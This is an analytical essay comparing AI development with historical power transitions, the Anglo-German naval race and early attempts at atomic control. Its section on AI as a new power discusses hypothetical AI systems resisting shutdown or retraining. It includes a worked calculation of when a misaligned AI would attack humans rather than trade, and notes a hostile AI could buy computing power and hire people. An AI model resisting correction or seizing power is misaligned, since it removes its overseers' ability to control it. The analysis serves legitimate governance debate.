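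Graham Allison of Harvard popularized a simpler version, which he called *Thucydides's Trap* after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power made war between them inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's Harvard project, describes sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. Allison doesn't think the United States and China are bound to fight, and the Belfer Center's page for his 2017 book, *Destined for War*, describes its purpose as preventing a war rather than predicting one.

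Twelve of Allison's sixteen cases ended in war, but that 75% is not the probability of a war between the United States and China. The figure depends heavily on which cases the list includes. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the list was meant to include every case since 1500, which would rule out selection bias. It also admits that there is no agreed measure of national power, so it is hard to see how Allison's team could know that they had found every case.

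*Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan, 2021) gives several peaceful cases that the list leaves out. Germany's economy overtook Russia's, Japan's overtook those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's has overtaken all five. Adding these nine pairs lowers the share of cases that ended in war from 75% to 48%. Chan also thinks the list should include the Opium Wars, which Western powers fought against a declining China, and the Spanish-American War. Adding those two as well raises the share to 52%.

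The list also lacks a comparison group. To show that a rising power makes war more likely, Allison would need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other, as China and the United States did in Korea. In *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, Hanania (2021) objects that Allison leaves out other variables that might explain the wars. The Belfer Center itself counts only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 as meeting its criteria, so most wars have other causes.

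Even a perfectly chosen list of sixteen cases would be a weak guide to the next one. If the cases were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 75% rate of war would run from about 50% to 90%. But they aren't independent, since the Habsburg dynasty fought in three of the twelve wars and Prussia or Germany in three more. All twelve wars also began before nuclear weapons existed. The list's two cases from after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunited Germany within Europe, ended without war between the rivals.

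### How a shift in power can prevent a deal

Counting wars doesn't explain why two states fight when both would be better off with a deal. Levy notes that power transition theory has no account of bargaining. James Fearon offered one in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), arguing that states may fight because a rising state cannot commit to being generous once it is strong.

In an invented example, two states share a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. The winner takes both prizes if they fight now, but only the second if they fight later. War subtracts 0.1 from each side's total. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance later.

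If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole of the first prize, worth 1. Later, the rising state needs to leave it only what it could expect from fighting then, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, so the declining state attacks. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 1.4 in total to a war, but the rising state would have to keep a promise to give up more than it needed to once it was the stronger side.

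The declining state would wait if the shift in power were smaller. With a 50% chance of winning later, it could get 1.4 by waiting. It would also wait if each side would lose more than 0.4 by fighting, and nuclear weapons push that loss far higher. Finally, it would wait if somebody could enforce the rising state's promise. On this account, a sudden jump in one country's AI would be dangerous because it would make the shift larger and faster, leaving less time to arrange enforcement.

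### The Anglo-German naval race

Around 1900 Britain faced two rising powers at once, the United States and Germany, so its history allows a comparison. American economic output had passed Britain's in the 1870s. Germany made half as much steel as Britain before 1870 and twice as much by 1914. In 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, thought a future war with America was "something more than a possibility".

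Britain chose to accommodate the United States. Its rule was to have as many battleships as the next two navies combined, but the Admiralty quietly stopped counting the American navy. British governments gave way over disputed borders in the Americas, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. Britain had no potential allies against the United States in the Western Hemisphere and more urgent worries closer to home.

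*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, traces the Anglo-German naval race to the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, large enough to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He expected Britain to accept Germany as an equal world empire in response. Instead, Britain built more ships and moved closer to France and Russia.

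In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with more heavy guns than any before it and steam turbines for speed. It outclassed every battleship afloat, including Britain's own, which reduced the value of Britain's large lead in older ships. Germany began building similar ships the next year. In 1909 many in Britain feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme. The government ended up ordering eight of the new ships in a single year, but the feared German surge did not come.

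In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in any European war, and the British wanted large cuts in German shipbuilding. According to 1914-1918-Online, such talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage.

The race ended without a treaty because Germany could not keep up. When war came, Britain had built or was building 45 of the new battleships and battlecruisers. Germany had 26, or 58% of the British number, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had aimed for. By then Germany was also spending more on its army, as Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905.

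The war began over a different rivalry, between Germany and Russia. Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia largely because it feared Russia, whose army was likely to outnumber Germany's by three to one by 1917. The German war plan assumed that Russia would take six weeks to mobilise, but new railways would cut that to two. Many German leaders wanted to fight while they could still win, as the declining state does in the example above. Chan therefore objects to histories that treat the war simply as a German challenge to Britain.

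The naval race helped determine who fought on which side, since it pushed Britain towards Germany's enemies. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* treats it as one of many causes of the war, but not the main one. That seems a fair judgement, and it counts against two common beliefs about AI. A race can end without a treaty or a war if one side falls too far behind, and its end doesn't bring safety if the suspicion and alliances outlast it.

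Battleships were easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure. They took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, yet the British still misjudged German plans in 1909.

### Breakthroughs or diffusion

Britain won the naval race by building more dreadnoughts, and would have gained little from being first if it had built only a few. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

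Ding argues against the *leading-sector* account of how technology makes states powerful. In this account, a country makes the breakthroughs in a few new, fast-growing industries, keeps most of the profits for a time, and turns its wealth into military strength. Chan's view is similar to the leading-sector account, since he measures national power by a country's ability to innovate at the frontier and pioneer leading industries.

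Ding's alternative, a *diffusion* account, concerns general-purpose technologies, which add little to a country's output until many industries have adopted them. Adoption takes decades because firms have to redesign their work around the new machines, and it requires many people with ordinary engineering skills. On this account, the country that adopts a technology most widely pulls ahead, even if another country invented it or has the best scientists. Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions.

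| Period | What the leading-sector account stresses | What Ding stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise, about 1780–1840 | British breakthroughs in industries such as cotton | Iron machinery spread through many British industries, helped by a large supply of skilled mechanics |
| The United States overtakes Britain, about 1870–1914 | New industries such as chemicals, in which Germany was very strong | Machine tools and standard parts spread widely in America, where many colleges trained mechanical engineers |
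| Japan's challenge to the United States, about 1960–2000 | Japan's gains in consumer electronics and memory chips | Computers spread more widely in the American economy, which had more people trained in software |

The leading-sector account fits Japan least well. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy because it was winning in those sectors, but it did not.

The two accounts lead to different AI policies. A government that believes in leading sectors funds a few elite laboratories and protects their breakthroughs by guarding secrets and denying advanced chips to rivals. If it believes in diffusion instead, it trains many more people to a competent standard, including at community colleges, and helps firms throughout the economy use AI. A government could do both, but secrecy and tight control over the best models make those models harder to spread at home.

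Ding's history is careful, but he has only three cases, and other explanations fit them. The United States in 1900 had abundant natural resources and a large domestic market. Japan's growth collapsed after 1990 partly because of a property crash and a banking crisis. The conclusions also depend heavily on which technology the historian picks as the important one in each period. Ding's statistical comparison of how computers spread in different countries supports his claim about skills, but it gives less support to the larger claim that diffusion decides which state leads.

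AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies if AI systems can do much of the work of fitting themselves into firms. Ding's account is about economic strength that builds over decades, so better technical colleges would do little to reassure a state that fears a crippling attack next year.

### Ferguson's case for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson is worried about the next few months. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American companies and the other between the United States and China. It compares the period to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

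Ferguson's main evidence is that Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws in software that much of the world relies on. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to eighteen months. Ferguson infers that for at least six months the United States had a cyberweapon that China lacked, and that Chinese leaders could reasonably fear an American attack and decide to act first. He thinks the obvious move would be against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist.

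In this scenario China behaves like the declining state in the bargaining example, although most writers treat it as the rising one. Its economy has been catching up, but its chances against an opponent with much better AI may be getting worse. Germany in 1914 was similarly rising relative to Britain but about to decline relative to Russia. Calling a state "rising" is therefore not very informative without specifying the rival and the kind of power being compared.

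Ferguson also doubts that better AI gives a country mastery over others. In its 2026 war with Iran, the American military used AI to help find targets and said it had struck more than 2,000 in four days. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines. The United States had not found an acceptable way to reopen it when Ferguson wrote in June.

He wants the United States and China to negotiate arms control for AI, as the Cold War superpowers did for nuclear weapons in the 1970s. While only they have the most advanced models, they should agree to stop others from getting models as capable as Mythos. He also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

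Ferguson's diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. He expects China to want limits now because it is behind and vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was in the same position after 1945, and by his own account it was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. An agreement that preserved an American lead would require China to accept the kind of disadvantage that Germany refused in 1912, so the United States would probably have to offer something substantial in return. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI but have not agreed to limit it.

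The estimate of six to eighteen months also makes a pact against proliferation harder to reach. If their shared monopoly lasts a year, the two governments will hardly have time to negotiate a pact unless they can slow the spread of the models first.

### AI systems as a new power

Near the end of his life, Henry Kissinger came to think of AI as an alien civilisation. Ferguson recalls Kissinger's 2018 warning that the achievements of the Enlightenment might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not understand. Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, also benefited from a recent epidemic and civil war in the empire, and from allies among its subject peoples. If AI systems came into conflict with humans, they too might find human allies.

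In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagines the newcomer in more detail, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI model. The model is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and thinks ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The essay is mostly hopeful and focuses on how such a country could advance medicine and reduce poverty.

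In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million geniuses that suddenly appears, and asks what a national security adviser would say about it. The adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use it, and what it would do to everyone else's jobs. Amodei's remedies include research into what goes on inside AI models, which is a little like gathering intelligence on a foreign government's intentions. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China. He is therefore using both great-power comparisons, since the geniuses may be a danger in themselves and may also serve whichever state owns the data centre.

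Amodei leaves open whether the geniuses have goals of their own. The word "country" suggests that they act together, and this is the weakest part of the comparison. Copies of one model share their dispositions, so a dangerous flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, but they don't necessarily share a plan. A million clerks with the same temperament, working for different employers, would not be a state. A real country also holds territory and can defend it, whereas a data centre belongs to a company and stops working if someone cuts the power, which is reassuring only while people can still do so. Amodei thinks that experiments, laws and physical processes would slow even geniuses down, so the country's power would not depend on its intelligence alone.

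In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider how humans and AI systems might make peace. They assume that companies will build systems that plan over long periods, and that some will have goals humans don't share. Humans will want to switch those systems off or retrain them, and the systems will have reason to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means trying to disable the other side.

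Their solution is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could then gain from many small trades, and war would put those gains at risk. The argument doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious or deserving good treatment. They think a right not to be harmed would do little for human safety because it would not create these gains.

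Suppose an AI system expects trade with humans to be worth 20 in total, while seizing everything would be worth 100 and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It would do better to trade if its chance of winning is below 20%, and to attack if it is higher. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the proposal depends on the system's chance of winning. Rights could keep the peace with a system that would probably lose a war, yet the system may become more capable every year. This is Fearon's problem, with humans as the declining state. Property rights might even speed up that decline, because a hostile system could use its earnings to buy computing power and hire people.

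The value of trade may also fall. Ferguson discusses the historian Matthew Lowenstein's comparison of humans to horses. Britain's horse population rose from about 1.3 million in 1811 to 3.3 million in 1911, despite a century of steam engines. Then motor vehicles and tractors took over horses' remaining work, and by 1965 British farms used only 21,000. Lowenstein argues that a less intelligent creature does well while a more intelligent one needs it, but may be ruined soon after that need ends.

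In one reply in Ferguson's paper, Seb Krier argues that humans keep a comparative advantage as long as a human and an AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. But a comparative advantage guarantees only that humans have something to trade, not that the trade pays enough to live on. A horse could still pull a cart in 1965, but for most farmers its work was worth less than the cost of keeping it. Unlike horses, humans own land, companies and machines, which could support them even if their labour were worth little, but only as long as AI systems respect human property.

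History gives mixed support to the idea that trade promotes peace. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the journalist Norman Angell argued that war between economies as closely connected as Britain's and Germany's could not be profitable. He was largely right about the costs, but the two countries went to war in 1914 even though they were important trading partners.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal also requires AI systems that have stable goals and can be held to a promise. A developer can copy, edit or delete a model, and it is unclear which copies a contract would bind, or whether it would still bind a model whose goals had changed in retraining. Developers would have no need to bargain if they could reliably give AI systems the goals they wanted, and AI systems would have little need to bargain if they were certain to win a war. The proposal would be most useful between these extremes, when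 AI systems could do serious damage but would probably lose.

### What the great-power comparisons assume

Comparing AI development to a contest between states assumes that each government controls the AI developed in its country. Ferguson himself gives reason to doubt this for the United States. He likens the leading American companies to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, and thinks a government regulator could restrain them no better than the FBI restrained the Mafia in the 1950s. If the companies don't fully control their systems either, a country's lead in AI may not make it stronger. The analogy of AI itself as a new power assumes this loss of control, but it may exaggerate how independent the systems are of the people who own and run them.

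The historical cases also unfolded slowly. Germany took about half a century to overtake British industry, and Ding's technologies took decades to spread. The danger Ferguson describes would develop within months. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires a long enough period in which humans and AI systems are useful to each other and neither can easily win. None of the historical cases shows what happens when a shift in power takes two years instead of fifty.

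Both comparisons also assume that each side can make and keep a promise. In the oldest case on Allison's list, Spain and Portugal avoided a war over newly discovered lands in 1494 by agreeing on a line dividing them, and they later recognised a common interest in keeping other powers out of the New World. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else, or in keeping AI systems under human control. But the 1494 settlement relied on both states' exhaustion from earlier wars and on a pope who could excommunicate either king. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so they would have to rely on checking each other's conduct.

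## The atomic bomb and the first attempts to control it, 1938 to 1949

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed giving up the atomic bomb, but no higher authority could have held either to its word. People use the history of this period to support two opposite AI policies. Some want a government to run a Manhattan Project for AI. Others want an international body to take charge of AI, as American officials proposed for atomic technology once the United States had the bomb.

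In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) treat the attempt at control as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They therefore put less weight on the failure itself than on how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) points out that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build the bomb, which gives us a little more to compare. A case like this can refute the claim that something never happens and show how one event led to another, but we can't infer from it how often to expect the same result.

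### Szilard and the campaign for secrecy

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and he published the finding almost at once. Splitting one atom releases very little energy. A bomb needs a *chain reaction*, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more than one other. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933. He patented it the next year and transferred the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret.

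Only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea before 1939. But when fission became public that January, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. Szilard meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. He eventually stopped Fermi from publishing. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published articles in March and April. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a nuclear project.

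Szilard had more success in the United States, though it is hard to say how much it mattered. He persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite would work for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered the mistake, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's paper might have corrected them. Yet Soviet scientists published the right answer in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. Szilard also stopped an article proposing a plutonium bomb, but the Germans worked out that idea for themselves. Soviet scientists guessed from the secrecy itself that the Americans were building a bomb, because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals.

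Katja Grace investigated in 2015 whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. She credits Szilard with several important predictions, including that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. She thinks he probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have made much difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

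Szilard was also trying to speed up the American bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium. Grace doubts that the committee caused the later acceleration, and Ord's account supports her. The committee had little money and poor leadership. When British scientists sent a report showing that a bomb was practical, the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his colleagues. The Americans committed fully only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied.

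Szilard was right years before almost everyone else, but once the key discovery was public, he was only about a week ahead. His example is therefore only mildly encouraging for people who hope to make AI safer by foreseeing its dangers.

### The Manhattan Project and the missing German bomb

By the end of the war, the United States had spent $1.83 billion on the bomb (about $30 billion in 2016 dollars), more than 99% of it in the last three years. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans, and about half a million worked on it at some point.

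The bomb project cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and most of the money went to factories. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took about 60% of the budget, while scientific research took 8%. Planners also paid for a second route, through plutonium, in case the first one failed. Both succeeded, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

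At first, the main aim of the British and American programmes was to avoid facing a German bomb without having one. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against a programme on this scale, and their scientists had still not achieved a chain reaction when Allied troops overran them in 1945. Ord finds it surprising that the British and Americans did so little to find out how far Germany had got, given that fear of Germany was a key reason for both programmes. American agents began a serious search only after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Late that year, they found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb.

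The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then officials had other reasons to continue. They hoped to avoid invading Japan, to end the war there before the Soviet Union could claim a share of the occupation, and to gain leverage over the Soviets in Europe. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, also said Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and had refused them. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman.

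The decision to start the Manhattan Project was reasonable. Germany had discovered fission, had good physicists and was at war, so its enemies could hardly assume that it would fail to build a bomb. Their limited efforts to check its progress are harder to defend. Governments that justify an AI race by pointing to a rival's programme should put real effort into finding out what the rival is doing. They should also expect their own crash programme to be difficult to stop if the rival turns out not to be racing, since the programme will by then have employees, sunk costs and new purposes. The Manhattan Project is only one example, and stopping is especially hard in wartime, but it gives some reason to be suspicious of a government that promises to stop if its rival isn't racing.

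### Soviet spies and the four-year lead

Soviet spies passed on perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages about the bomb. John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary in London, sent a summary of the crucial British report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of the report. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned through espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, supplied a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945.

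Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Many of them believed in communism and took offence at offers of money, and the Soviet Union was an ally at the time. The Soviets guarded their own laboratory in Moscow less carefully. A physicist who got lost on his way there asked some children for directions, and one told him it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb.

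The Americans revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb would work, when they used one on Hiroshima in August 1945. Until then, a government that paid for a bomb risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Rosenthal and Stern point out that the attack removed this risk, in an extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. The Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

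In 1944 two of the US government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, disagreed because he thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium. One American war plan was based on the assumption that the US monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

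Ord argues that AI developers should research safety alongside the rest of their work, rather than making their systems more powerful first and turning to safety just before they reach general intelligence. Even if they guarded their work as closely as Los Alamos did, he expects the key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety research.

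Ord admits that only the Soviets had such success, and that their network of idealistic recruits may have been unusual. His guess that spying will remain effective seems sensible, and leaks could shorten a lead in AI even more than his comparison implies. The Soviets took almost four years to test a bomb after receiving Fuchs's description of it, because they still had to obtain uranium and build reactors and chemical plants. Someone who copied the weights of an AI model would have the finished product at once and need only enough chips to run it. Ord's conclusion also assumes that safety methods developed on today's systems will work on much more powerful ones, and the history of the bomb is not evidence either way.

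These four years also provide some evidence about whether a monopoly gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Byrnes at first took a hard line with the Soviets, but turned to cooperation when he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. Several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never attacked. The public was tired of war, and planners didn't know where many Soviet atomic sites were. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe.

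The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon yet built, but it could not dictate to the Soviet Union. Better AI might remove some of the obstacles to doing so, for example by locating hidden sites. But American ignorance may also have prevented an attack, which Zaidi and Dafoe think would have been more likely if officials had known how quickly the Soviet programme was advancing.

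### How international control would have worked

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over international control. Churchill dismissed the idea. Ord believes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bohr only made Roosevelt suspect him of being a security risk. Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right, because Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that September to have Bohr's activities investigated.

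Few people could work on how to control the bomb while it was secret. Bohr's proposal didn't say how control would work, and other early plans were also vague. In January 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, asked a panel of experts for a more practical plan. The panel, whose leading scientist was Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March.

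The panel concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to prove that the owner was not diverting any of it. Their task would be simpler if countries were forbidden to own such plants, because finding a nationally owned plant would then prove a violation, even if its owner claimed to be making fuel.

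The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. It would also study weapons, so that its staff could recognise new threats. The Authority would spread its plants among different countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and each country seized the plants on its territory, none would get far ahead. Countries could still run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the panel hoped would be very difficult to use in a bomb.

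Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch opened his speech in June 1946, as Williams (2005) recounts, by telling delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His plan kept the authority but changed several other parts of the report. It would have worked roughly as follows:

1. A treaty would create the authority and set penalties for violations. No member of the United Nations Security Council could veto them.
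2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.
3. It would own or manage the activities that were dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. Private companies could continue mining and refining.
4. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Like Baruch's plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have had the United States give up its bombs last. But the report relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, while Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violations, possibly including atomic attack.

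Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium supplies. Baruch's plan, he argued, required them to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

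In December 1946, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Boudreaux and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2025, blame the plan's failure on its unfairness, according to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* did complain that the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, a more balanced plan might have had a chance.

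Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic. They report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control. He was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, expected to catch up, and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

Even a more flexible Soviet leader would have had reason to fear the inspections. The American military would have accepted only inspectors who could look almost anywhere, and such inspectors would have learned where to aim the bombs. Some Americans were arguing for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. A fairer sequence of steps would not have solved this problem.

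Many American officials were half-hearted too. The army was shrinking, and they wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Secrecy also left them badly informed about what they would be giving up. A war plan of January 1946 assumed the air force had 196 bombs, when the United States had about seven. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress, and Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report partly because he refused to be its "messenger boy". He then spent months fighting the Soviet veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

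Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. A fairer plan would probably still have failed because of Stalin, and a more cooperative Stalin might still have refused inspections. Since all these causes were present at once, a single case can't show which would have been enough alone. There is also less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones.

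Boudreaux and colleagues still make a useful point for AI when they argue that a rival won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Fairness may not be enough to get a plan accepted, but without it even a willing rival has a reason to refuse.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, funded partly through multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The proposal shares the original project's aim of obtaining a decisive capability before a rival does. President Donald Trump's November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission also compares the mission's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission has a different aim. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data to train AI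 systems that will speed up research.

The Manhattan Project succeeded largely because the government paid for factories that no company would have built, since enriched uranium had no commercial market in 1942. AI companies already have customers and investors, so public money would make less difference. A government could still help them get electricity and protect their secrets, but it would be joining an existing industry of rival firms whose employees can change jobs. Ord expects secrets to be even harder to keep in a commercial setting than they were in wartime.

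The bomb's designers also had a better idea of what they needed than AGI developers do. Four years before Hiroshima, the British report estimated that a bomb would take 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times as much, but would have worked with less than half of what it had. The report underestimated the cost by much more. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much as the one it described, though a rich government could make up the difference. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AGI, or say how much research would be enough to keep it under control. Those estimates are harder to make because AGI, unlike a bomb, could adapt to what people do.

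A bomb project also has a clear end point. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI increases continuously. Without a sudden jump in capability, the managers of an AGI project might never be able to say they had won and slow down.

All this makes the Manhattan Project a weak argument for a crash programme in AI. It shows that a government can complete an enormous technical project quickly when it has the money and the basic science is understood. Of the five powers that tried to build a bomb, only the United States succeeded before the war ended, and its monopoly lasted four years.

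### International control of AI

The Acheson-Lilienthal panel could propose international ownership because there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry to take over. AI is already used throughout the economy, so an authority that owned all of it would be too large to be practical. An authority might instead own only the biggest data centres, or only those that train the most advanced systems. Private companies would still have much more to lose than they did in 1946, when Baruch was already protecting mining firms' interests.

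A narrower authority would need a way to tell dangerous AI from the rest. The panel's hopes for denatured fuel give planners a reason not to rely on a technical solution that nobody has demonstrated. Groves and several scientists criticised denaturing soon after the report came out, and nobody has made it work. But the lack of an obvious dividing line does not rule out international control of AI, since nuclear technology didn't come with one either. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that governments had to negotiate the line, and that most later crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where it lay.

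Zaidi and Dafoe think that radical plans got a serious hearing in 1946 partly because people had seen what the bomb did to two cities, at the end of a war that had discredited ordinary politics. The dangers of advanced AI are more theoretical, and no AI system has caused anything like the destruction of Hiroshima. Some people therefore expect governments to act only after a disaster. A disaster that revealed how powerful AI had become could have opposite effects in different countries, as Hiroshima did. The bombing helped persuade many Americans that the bomb needed international control, and it convinced Stalin that he needed a bomb.

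Other differences make control look easier now. Governments can discuss AI openly before a crisis, while Bohr and his colleagues had to work in secret. The great powers also know more about each other than they did in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the powers' interests are less directly opposed. They add that a fair bargain would have been easier to find if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. If Anthropic is right about how soon others could match Claude Mythos Preview, neither side today has a monopoly as secure as the American one seemed when Baruch made his offer.

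## Nuclear deterrence, inspection and non-proliferation as models for AI

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for a more modest system to contain nuclear weapons. It combines inspections, a non-proliferation treaty, controls on bomb materials, and the threat of retaliation. Recent proposals for AI tend to borrow from this system.

In 2025, Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web, then followed up references. She included works that dealt mainly with AI's risks or governance and explicitly used nuclear history or strategy. She left out works that barely discussed a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI.

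She sorts the works by the problem they address. One group covers the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control. The other groups deal with security between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

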